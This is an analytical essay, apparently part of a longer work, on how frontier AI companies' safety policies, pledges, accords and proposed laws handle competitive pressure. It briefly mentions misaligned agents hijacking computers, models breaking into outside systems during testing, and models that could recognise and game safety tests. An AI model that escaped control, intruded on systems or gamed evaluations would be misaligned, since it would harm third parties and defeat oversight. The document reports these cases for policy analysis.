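A company that believes it is dangerous to deploy transformative AI too early can promise to be careful whatever its rivals do, or only as long as they are careful too. In a stag hunt, either promise could help give rivals the assurance they need to be careful themselves. An unconditional promise gives them more assurance, but keeping it puts the company at a disadvantage if a rival is careless. In 2025 and 2026, several leading AI companies added provisions about their rivals' behaviour to their safety policies.

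### OpenAI's clause about rivals

A safety policy is a company's published statement of which dangers it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Anthropic published the first one for frontier AI in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since adopted similar policies, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model at the High level could make such harm significantly easier to cause, and OpenAI must have safeguards before deploying it. A model at the Critical level could cause severe harm in a new way. OpenAI must also have safeguards while developing such a model, and must halt development until it has worked out what they should be.

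OpenAI announced a clause about rivals along with this version, in April 2025. As OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains, the company may adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI set itself four conditions:

- It must rigorously confirm that the risks have actually changed.
- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
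- It must judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It must keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's.

The reasoning is based on marginal risk, the danger a release adds to that already created by other systems. If anyone can get help with a weapon from a rival's model without safeguards, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model will annoy its customers and protect hardly anyone.

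Suppose three companies have safeguards that stop 90% of attempts at misuse, and a fourth releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 20%. If the first three all had a clause like OpenAI's, each could lower its safeguards to just above 20%, provided it judged that this added little to the total danger. The clause wouldn't let any of the three lower its safeguards first, but it would let all of them follow one careless company.

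How much the third condition protects depends on the kind of harm. A person who wants to misuse AI will choose the least guarded model available, so a second poorly guarded model may add little danger. Loss of control is different, because each company's system can fail separately. If each poorly guarded system has an independent 5% chance of escaping control, the chance that at least one of four escapes is almost 19%. A company that applied the condition honestly might relax its protections against misuse, but it would have much less excuse for relaxing those against loss of control.

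OpenAI would make this judgement itself. An internal group of safety leaders makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee oversees the decision. Outsiders would learn of an adjustment but couldn't block it. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it came out. OpenAI said in 2026 that the framework remained the foundation of its approach. But Axios reported after the break-in at Hugging Face that the company would rewrite its safety rules.

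Google DeepMind and Meta handled the same problem differently in their February 2025 frameworks. Google DeepMind recommended its safeguards to the whole industry, and warned that its own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. Meta set its highest threshold at models that would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe. If a rival had already released a model that could do the same damage, Meta's model might no longer count as unique, and could fall below the threshold without Meta changing its policy or announcing anything. This makes Meta's approach the least visible of the three.

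### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's first policy promised that the company would pause if its models were about to reach a new level of danger before it had adequate protections, regardless of what its rivals were doing. PC Gamer quotes the original wording: the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation.

On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a version that dropped this promise. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem, in which choices that make sense for each party lead to a bad result for all. The total danger depends on what every developer does. If one paused to add protections while others carried on without them, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic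 wrote that this hadn't happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

The policy now separates what Anthropic expects to do regardless of its rivals from what it recommends for the whole industry. The difference is clearest for AI that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that doubled the pace of AI progress. With such a system, Anthropic could keep all its own promises and still fall short of the standard it recommends. Anthropic recommends that the developer make a strong argument that nobody, including a team backed by a leading state, would become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using or stealing the system. Anthropic itself promises to carry out ambitious security research, keep and analyse records of all critical development work, assess the model's alignment, and publish a report on the risks, which at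 least one outside expert will review.

Anthropic has also made some commitments that apply only when it can be confident that other relevant developers are following the recommendations. OpenAI, by contrast, keeps to its stricter standard until it confirms that a rival has been careless. Companies hide their internal models from one another, so the confidence Anthropic requires will be hard to get, and if every company waited for it, none would start following the recommendations.

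PC Gamer interpreted Anthropic's new policy as abandoning its core commitment because everybody else was pressing ahead. This is a fair description of the text, since a promise to pause matters most when pausing would make the company fall behind, and the new policy removes the obligation in that case. But Anthropic was likely to break an unconditional promise under pressure, so rivals would have been unwise to rely on it. By withdrawing the promise openly, the company at least let them know that it no longer applied.

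Readers of the new policy wondered whether it still allowed a pause. In April, Anthropic added a clarification that it remained free to pause development whenever it saw fit (Anthropic, 2026). Any company has that freedom, so the clarification gives rivals no reason to expect a pause.

The revised policy does add more outside scrutiny. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the company's board, can now request outside reviews of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. Anthropic also publishes a list of safety goals and grades its own progress, though it doesn't regard the goals as hard commitments. In April 2026 it reported that it had met two of them by launching security research projects and finishing an internal report on data retention. A company can complete tasks like these without delaying its models.

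Anthropic has reported breaking its own rules before. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had left basic techniques out of some evaluations. It then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, because it thought a tight deadline led to rushed testing. The lapses were small and the reason for the change was sensible, but the same company made the rule, noticed the breach and relaxed the rule. A rival deciding whether to trust a more important promise would have to consider that.

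### The call to slow down

On September 12, 2026, seven months after Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, its chief executive asked the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had begun to speed up its own development and had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer. The second was the break-in at Hugging Face. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet with a lasting network of hijacked computers.

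Amodei thought that a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when campaigners first proposed one. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so researchers would have learned little from studying them. He compared this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He believed that researchers could learn a great deal from current models, and that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. This is also a reply to the complaint that a pause only postpones the problem, but it holds only if companies spend the extra time on safety.

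His plan had three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order.

The first was for every frontier developer to admit *embedded evaluators*, outside experts who work inside the company with the same kind of access as employees. They would check whether the company was keeping its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trained its models. Amodei called this the key step in making any promise to slow down verifiable, and committed Anthropic to it without waiting for other developers. Anthropic had begun working with such evaluators by the end of November.

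The second step was for companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third was for democratic governments to seek what agreement they could with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify that those governments complied.

The third step has had a mixed reception in Washington. The White House set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei later praised. But The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026) reports that the president turned down wider cooperation soon after a summit with Xi Jinping.

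Support within the industry came quickly. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Altman and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, both responded favourably. In *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI*, Cheng (2026) called it a rare moment for competing labs to agree on something so critical. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter in favour of a slowdown. The signatures show that the worry was widely shared in the field, but they couldn't commit any company to slowing down.

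Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, had suggested in July that the United States lead a standards body, modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, to test frontier models. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve*, reports that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were already discussing such a body before Amodei's essay appeared. Musk wanted the leading American companies and three or four Chinese ones to test one another's models before release. Rivals have the skill and the motive to find faults, but also a motive to exaggerate them and delay a competitor's launch.

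These proposals are mostly about testing. A company could still develop its next model as fast as it liked unless failing a test had consequences. Miranda Bogen, who directs the governance lab at the Center for Democracy and Technology, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". She meant tools such as common ways of measuring danger and a duty to fix the faults testers find.

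### Why competition law gets in the way

Amodei acknowledged that some of the most useful forms of coordination would be "legally challenging" without government support. American and European law forbids rivals from agreeing to restrict competition, and an agreement to limit output is one of the clearest violations. If OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to release no new model before June, or to cap the computing power they used for training, they would be limiting what their customers could buy. Under the main US statute, the Sherman Act, a company can be fined up to $100 million and an executive can be imprisoned for up to ten years. Customers who lose money can sue for three times their losses.

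Good intentions are not a sufficient defence under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a professional society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete for contracts on price. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous structures. The Court refused to consider whether competition harmed safety in their profession, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition and only Congress could make an exception. AI companies that agreed among themselves to slow down for safety would be making a similar argument.

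Competition regulators have reason to distrust agreements among rivals to hold back. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. The companies had the technology to do better, and the agreement protected each from the risk that a rival would use it. An agreement among leading AI companies could likewise protect their profits or keep out newcomers, even if the companies didn't intend it to.

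Competition law allows companies to slow down in several ways. A company may slow down on its own, even in response to a rival slowing down, as the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model do. Rivals may jointly ask a government for a law. They can also often agree on safety standards, since American courts usually weigh the benefits of a shared standard against any harm to competition.

The legal risk grows when rivals discuss their plans. Two companies in a stag hunt each want to know what the other is training and when it expects to finish, which is the same information that two companies running a cartel would want to exchange. Even a public offer to slow down if others do carries some risk, because the US Federal Trade Commission has treated public invitations to fix prices as unlawful. An outside evaluator might reassure each company at less legal risk by confirming that the other is complying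 without revealing its plans.

The law is a real obstacle to an agreed speed limit, the measure that reduces the danger most in Gan's model. It doesn't excuse a company from measures it could take alone, and it is a weak explanation for late safety reports or unmonitored tests. A government could remove the obstacle by exempting a particular agreement from the law or by setting the limit itself.

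### The White House accord and the Paris Call

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of control that companies training and deploying frontier models should set up:

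1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and deployment. They cover cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from getting into other people's systems.
2. A separate internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
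4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and makes sure that the company acts.

The layers address faults that contributed to that summer's accidents. OpenAI had monitoring tools that it failed to use on the test that went wrong, and a second team assigned to check might have noticed the lapse. Using an outside auditor goes further than many companies had gone. But the company employs the people in the first two layers, and the auditor reports to its board, so a rival would learn little about whether the company was being careful.

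The accord has no penalties and no limit on speed. Trump called it "morally binding" and said that AI companies should police themselves. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, an adviser to Trump on AI, said the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

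Gan's model predicts that the accord won't slow the race. Google made four launches in roughly the first seven weeks after the signing, which is consistent with that prediction. But a company may train its models long before it launches them, so launches are only a rough guide to the pace of development.

Basu reports that on the day of the signing, Altman said OpenAI would put off selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". A company without public shareholders has fewer people demanding growth. But OpenAI was also reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors, who would want growth too.

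The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on November 9. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed it, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

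Sharing alerts could be valuable even without enforcement. Anthropic found its own accidents because OpenAI had disclosed one, and a company loses little by warning others about a fault it has already fixed. An agreement to slow down is much harder to sustain, because a company that breaks it gets ahead of those that keep it. The absence of Google and Meta matters less for alerts than it would for a slowdown, because every warning helps whoever receives it, while two fast companies can undo much of the benefit of the others slowing down.

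### Anthropic slows down alone

On November 30, less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called for legislation and said the company had voluntarily delayed the start of training for its next model. The delay, from November to January, would last at least six weeks and give Anthropic time to protect the model against theft and improve its alignment. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, adds that no security incident prompted the delay and that Anthropic would extend it if necessary. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that the company had also paused the general release of new advanced models.

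Six weeks is almost half of a three-month lead, and Amodei says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In Gan's model, a lab that delayed all its progress by six weeks while its rivals carried on would lose roughly 4% of its expected payoff. Anthropic will lose less time than that. Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026) quotes a TechCrunch report that smaller-scale research is continuing, which Amodei expects to make up "some (but far from all) of the delay". But Anthropic has also moved more than 100 technical staff off teams that make its models more capable and onto alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, which will cause a slowdown not counted in the six weeks.

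Outsiders can't easily tell how much of the delay is a sacrifice. In the comments on *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), one reader asked whether Anthropic might simply have finished one round of training and be using its computers for the next stage of work on the same models. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a false announcement this public. That is a fair point, but an exaggeration is harder to expose than a lie. If Anthropic would have waited four of the six weeks anyway, its announcement would still be literally true.

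Anthropic also began an experiment. After training any later model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model for research that makes future models more capable. Amodei wants to guard against models that build better versions of themselves without human guidance, and sees the wait as a small first step towards a speed limit. He suggests that a future law require a wait of at least 60 days.

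The wait slows development by much less than 14 days, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If the new one would make their work 20% faster, they fall behind by 20% of 14 days' work, or about 2.8 days. A 60-day wait would put them about 12 days behind. If a new model doubled the speed of research, the 14-day wait would put them 14 days behind, so the rule slows development more as AI contributes more to the research. For now the main benefit is that Anthropic has two weeks to study a model before relying on it to help build the next one.

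None of the promises made so far sets a penalty for breaking it, and they differ greatly in what they say about speed:

| Promise | Limit on speed | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety policy | Development halts at the Critical level until OpenAI has specified safeguards | An internal safety group and a board committee |
| Anthropic's safety policy | None required | Anthropic, with outside reviewers for some reports |
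| Embedded evaluators at Anthropic | None | The evaluators |
| White House accord | None | Company staff, an outside auditor and a board committee |
| Paris Call | None | Outside testers "where appropriate" |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | 14 days before a new model helps improve later ones | Anthropic; evaluators with enough access could confirm it |
| Anthropic's training delay | At least six weeks, once | Anthropic; evaluators with enough access could confirm it |

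Laws give some of the written policies limited force. California requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But Anthropic addresses that law in a separate document from its main policy, and OpenAI has published a separate framework for its legal obligations that uses only the relevant parts of its own policy. For a court to enforce a promise, the promise would therefore have to appear in the document that covers the company's legal obligations.

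Anthropic has therefore done more to slow down since dropping its promise to pause than the promise ever publicly required. Its actions are better evidence of concern than its policy is, but they give rivals less assurance, because rivals learned of the delay only after it had begun and can't count on another.

### The race to the top

Amodei believes that a careful company can improve its rivals' behaviour without any agreement. He calls this the race to the top, and distinguishes it from a contest to finish a safe system before someone else finishes a dangerous one. Anthropic publishes its safety techniques, which other companies can adopt. Responsible practices attract talented staff, which encourages rivals to match those practices. Detailed public reports on risk help society oversee the whole industry. Amodei accepts that commercial competition also drives a race to the bottom, but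 considers the race to the top a powerful way to counteract it.

Amodei's evidence comes from recruiting. He says that many of the thousands of candidates Anthropic has recruited chose the company because of some responsible practice. When one accepts an offer, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that this practice was the reason. "Almost without fail", he writes, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few candidates have said so. He has sometimes seen customers and the media have a similar effect.

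This mechanism is plausible because good researchers are scarce and companies pay a great deal to hire them. But Amodei doesn't name the practices or the companies, and a rival can be interested in a practice without adopting it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the approach but warns that candidates may praise a practice to fit in at Anthropic, which would lead rivals to overestimate how much recruits care about it. The mechanism also depends on safety-minded researchers being willing to work for frontier developers, which Bengio has urged them not to do.

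Safety policies provide evidence, independent of Amodei's word, that companies copy one another's safety practices, at least when those practices are mostly testing and writing reports. Eleven companies followed Anthropic in adopting a safety policy, and GovAI notes that these policies became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. OpenAI acknowledges in its 2025 framework that two kinds of report it had introduced parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework helped to shape its criteria. There is less evidence that companies copy more demanding practices. Soon after Amodei committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, its rivals signed an accord calling for an outside auditor, but without the employee-like access that he had described as the key to verification.

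Mowshowitz, who writes regularly about AI, has a more basic objection. Anthropic's strategy requires it to stay at or near the front, which pushes other companies to build superintelligence faster as well as to copy its safety practices. Amodei acknowledges that the race to the top works better for the leading company, "but being ahead also accelerates the field", and says that it still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Mowshowitz takes this as a reason not to lead, because a company that can set a good example from second place could keep much of the benefit while putting less pressure on its rivals. He also thinks the standards Anthropic is racing towards are still badly inadequate, so they don't justify the extra speed.

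Who is right depends on how much rivals respond to Anthropic's speed and how much to its example. In Gan's model, rivals respond substantially to speed. When one lab slows down sharply, the other two also slow down, though by much less. If real companies behaved similarly, Anthropic could slow the whole field by slowing down, and its training delay is a small test of that. But the model leaves out how a company's example influences hiring and laws, which is the benefit Amodei claims. Nobody has measured the two effects together. A record of when each company adopted a practice and which competitors already had it would at least show how quickly good examples spread.

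Karpf, a media scholar at George Washington University, objects to the industry setting its own rules. He accepts that Amodei is sincere and agrees that commercial incentives can drive a race to the bottom. But he argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. He also argues that the company puts its commercial ambitions first, since Amodei was not worried enough to delay selling its shares to the public.

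Karpf's main example is embedded evaluators. Amodei cites the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent, and Karpf replies that banks admit them only because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He argues that evaluators at Anthropic would work beside people earning far more, and that many would eventually apply for jobs there. If the company's own backers paid them at the same rate, they would hardly be independent. Karpf compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose fraud it failed to stop. He also quotes the writer SE Gyges, who argues that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it.

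Ball (2026), in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, quotes Amodei conceding about Anthropic's long safety reports that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Evaluators inside the company could notice these omissions, which would be an improvement even if they couldn't order changes.

Karpf is less fair in saying that Amodei trusts the industry to regulate itself. The first essay called for governments to require embedded evaluators at every frontier developer, and the second proposed binding legislation. Hassabis's model, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, is a private body, but US law requires most securities brokers to join it, and a government agency supervises it. Karpf's criticism applies much better to the measures already in place, because Anthropic can end its evaluators' access, shorten the 14-day wait or start its training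 run early without anyone's permission.

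## Rules that bind every developer

A law could make those decisions for Anthropic and bind its rivals too. In the prisoner's dilemma between Firm A and Firm B, a penalty of more than one point for being Fast makes both firms careful without either having to trust the other. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Adam Schiff (2026), a US senator from California, welcomes the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies but wants Congress to require them at every company.

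Laws can change a company's incentives in several ways. Disclosure rules and audits change what rivals and the public know about its precautions. Liability changes who pays for the harm it causes. If a company needs approval before release, it gains less by finishing an unsafe model early. A limit on how fast companies may develop AI slows the race directly.

| Law or proposal | Main tools | Status in December 2026 |
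|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Published safety frameworks, incident reports | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Annual independent audits | Takes effect at the start of 2027, with audits from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Inspections, limits on sale, fines | Commission has had these powers over general-purpose models since August 2, 2026 |
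| FRONTIER Act | Independent evaluation, power to block models | Revised bill, not law |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before release | Senate bill, not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Safety standards, liability, limits on growth | Discussion draft |
| California's SB 27 | Limits on research computing, waiting period | New bill; limits would start in April 2027 |
| Amodei's waiting period | 60 to 90 days before a new model helps build the next | Proposal to Congress |

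Unfinished federal bills expire when a new Congress begins on January 3, 2027, so the sponsors of FRONTIER and MONITOR will have to introduce them again.

### Disclosure and audits

SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law lets companies design their own precautions because they have most of the technical knowledge, and lets officials check what they report. According to the report, the law is also meant to produce evidence for better rules later, since lawmakers who act too early may entrench rules that don't work and those who wait may leave the public exposed.

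New York and Illinois have adopted similar laws. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York's law covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report a serious incident. Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

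These laws can help companies in a stag hunt, because an audit that confirms a rival completed its tests gives a firm a reason to complete its own. But SB 53 lets each company write the framework it has to follow, which may encourage companies to promise less. Stopping after 20 days would break a promise to test for 30 days, but probably not a promise to do "appropriate" testing.

The penalties are also small. New York can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation, which a company with $40 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 13 minutes. If breaking the rules got a model to market one day sooner, the extra sales could easily exceed the fine. Bad publicity might hurt more, but only if customers care about the violation.

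Audits make false reports riskier, but a company that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one, as New York drivers did with inspection garages. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft that would let AI companies pay their evaluators, provided the payment didn't depend on the results. That rule would forbid a bonus for a favourable report, but an evaluator could still expect to lose next year's contract if its report was strict. A regulator could prevent this by assigning the evaluators and paying them from a fee on all developers.

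The federal government has also begun to press for audits without a new law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that a White House group called the SI Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

### Liability

A company that has to compensate everyone its models harm has a reason to consider harm to outsiders when deciding how much to test. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. For example, if a model broke into an organisation's systems during testing, the organisation could claim compensation from the developer.

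Under ordinary negligence law, a victim usually has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care. Competition can make this harder to show, because if every developer skips a certain test, each can argue that skipping it is normal. Courts don't have to accept this argument. In 1932 a US appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for losses in a storm because their boats lacked working radios, although most tugs at the time had none. But a developer can't be sure how a court will decide, and may gamble on winning.

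Amodei wants to keep liability based on fault and says obeying an AI safety law shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits. Otherwise, a company that met the legal minimum would have little reason to do more. He also thinks liability alone can't ensure safety, and Mowshowitz agrees.

A careless developer can still gain because it benefits from speed immediately and may not have to pay damages for years. It may also put a risky project in a subsidiary with few assets. For the largest disasters, the company couldn't pay the full damages even if it lost in court, and after a permanent loss of control there might be no court to sue in.

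### Approval before release

Suppose a law forbids a company to sell a model until it has applied the four-month safety method from the opening case. A company that skips the method finishes its model sooner but can't sell it, so a careful company no longer has to fear that a careless rival will reach the market first.

The MONITOR Act would create what Hashim and colleagues describe as a full licensing system for advanced models, with independent organisations checking the models. FRONTIER would also let the government block dangerous models, but it has no binding federal safety standards. Under SAFE, government evaluators would test models against government standards.

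When the evidence about a model's safety is uncertain, whether it can be released depends on who has the burden of proof. A regulator can block the model for lack of evidence if the company must show that it is safe, but not if the government must show that it is dangerous. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress would have put the burden on the government. According to Bot Mutiny, officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that safety advocates thought this would make dangerous models harder to stop, and that Anthropic agreed to revise the bill.

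A developer could still benefit from an unapproved model by using it for research, and four months of faster research might be worth more than four months of sales. SAFE addresses this by requiring tests before internal deployment too. Developers could also train models to do well on the regulator's tests without making them safer in real use, which is a particular danger with models that can recognise when they are being tested.

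The European Commission can evaluate general-purpose AI models and restrict their sale, though EU rules don't require approval before release. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026) reports that fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a large company, 3% is about 11 days of revenue, a far stronger deterrent than New York's fine. A company might still accept that fine in exchange for a lead of several months, but losing access to the European market would cost it much more.

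The EU law exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, which leaves a gap for internal work. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026) says that some lawyers think this exemption covers the tests in which models broke into outside systems. The Commission may soon test that view. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as early as that month.

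### When the government acts directly

The US government has already forced a company to withdraw AI models even though it has no licensing law, an episode Lawfare describes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A presidential order in June called for a voluntary system under which officials could examine the most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it explicitly did not require a licence. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Customers regained access on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

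The episode shows that a government can stop a release quickly. It also gives every other developer a reason to cooperate with a nominally voluntary system. But a company can't plan its safety work around an approval rule unless it knows what the rule requires. According to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026), the administration was still withholding details of the system in early November. A secret standard might stop a dangerous model, but a careful company can't be sure that its rivals face the same treatment.

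Export controls are also a poor tool for slowing research. Congress designed them to keep technology from foreign buyers and adversaries, and a company that withdraws a model from customers can keep using it to develop the next one. The AI Futures Project still believes that the US government could require companies to slow down now with almost no preparation. A reader replied that no law permits this. The June action shows that officials can find legal authority to stop a sale, but it doesn't settle whether they could slow internal research.

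### A legal speed limit

Under Amodei's proposed law, a company that develops a significantly more capable model could not use it to improve future models for the first 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. The wait would apply to every frontier developer, so a company that observed it wouldn't fall behind its American rivals.

The wait would slow AI progress by less than the extra year or two that Amodei hoped for in September. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. At the 60-day ratio, a one-year delay would require a wait of nearly six months.

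Each wait delays progress by much less than its full length, because research continues with the previous model, but the delays add up. If each 60-day wait delayed progress by 20 days, the total delay over six generations of models would be 120 days.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives similar estimates. Waiting 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are medians with wide uncertainty. They also come from the AI Futures Project, where Lifland works, so they don't independently confirm Gould and Bostock's result. By the same modelling, Anthropic's six-week training delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because its other research continues. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly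 too low.

A company could weaken the waiting period by improving its model in many small steps, none of which makes it "significantly" more capable than the last version. Lifland's estimates assume that the rule covers every improvement. California's SB 27, which state senator Josh Becker introduced in December 2026, addresses this problem by starting the wait whenever a developer changes the model. Until the wait is over, a very large developer could train and test the model, sell access to it or use it for safety work, but couldn't use it to automate frontier research.

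The bill would also cap the share of computing power that such developers use for frontier research, according to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It would cover companies that have spent over $1 billion on this research in the past year and have trained at least one model above a set size. Lifland and colleagues strongly support the bill, but they advised one of the organisations sponsoring it.

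Even with a cap on the share of computing power that a company uses for research, the total amount it uses can keep growing. If a company's computing power doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a company that cuts research's share from 50% to 25% will be using as much for research as before after six months. The cap would still slow later growth compared with no rule, but lawmakers would have to lower it repeatedly to keep the amount constant. A company might also label capability research as safety work, since many techniques serve both purposes.

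The SAFE AI Act would give more discretion to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the part of the Commerce Department that tests AI models. CAISI could require companies to set and obey limits on how fast capabilities grow or on the resources used to develop them. It could also require meaningful human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

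Reece (2026), in *Today's AI safety posts*, contrasts Amodei's plan with one from Altman and his OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman, who want evolving limits on how much smarter than people AI may become. Their reason is that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if nobody could understand it. A limit would remove the reward for racing beyond it, but companies could still race to reach it. Regulators would also need a reliable way to compare a model's intelligence with a person's, whereas they can enforce a waiting period by checking dates in company records.

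### Whether rules protect the largest companies

The companies calling for rules might benefit from them. An annual audit that costs $5 million would take about 0.01% of the revenue of a company that brings in $40 billion, but 5% for a company that brings in $100 million. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that large American companies are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese models erode their commercial advantage. Scientific American notes that an earlier Anthropic call for a pause came days after the company confidentially filed to sell shares, which some sceptics took as a sign that the call was a business strategy.

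Legislators can reduce this problem by exempting small developers. New York's law applies only above $500 million in revenue, and SB 27 only above $1 billion in research spending. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the original FRONTIER Act also based its requirements on a developer's size. Such rules put most of the burden on the companies that supposedly want protection. But a well-funded newcomer could build a dangerous model before it had $500 million in revenue, so research spending is a better test than revenue.

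Large companies can also use their influence to get weak rules. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that Anthropic's draft bill was much weaker than FRONTIER and could have prevented stronger laws later. The draft would have overridden some state laws, although Amodei wrote the next month that federal law should mainly set a minimum and leave states free to go further.

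A federal law that replaces state laws could be especially valuable to companies that dislike strict state rules. *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (Newsweek, 2026) describes a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that would override state laws on AI model development for three years. FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE would all leave stronger state laws in place. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) calls SAFE a floor rather than a ceiling.

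A company's self-interest is a good reason to read its proposals closely, but the danger can still be real and a particular rule useful. A speed limit that applied equally to Anthropic and OpenAI would slow both, whatever their reasons for supporting it. The objection that a rule serves its backers is strongest against rules that let established companies choose their own auditors or that impose heavy paperwork on competitors too small to be dangerous.

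### Regulators who are too slow or know too little

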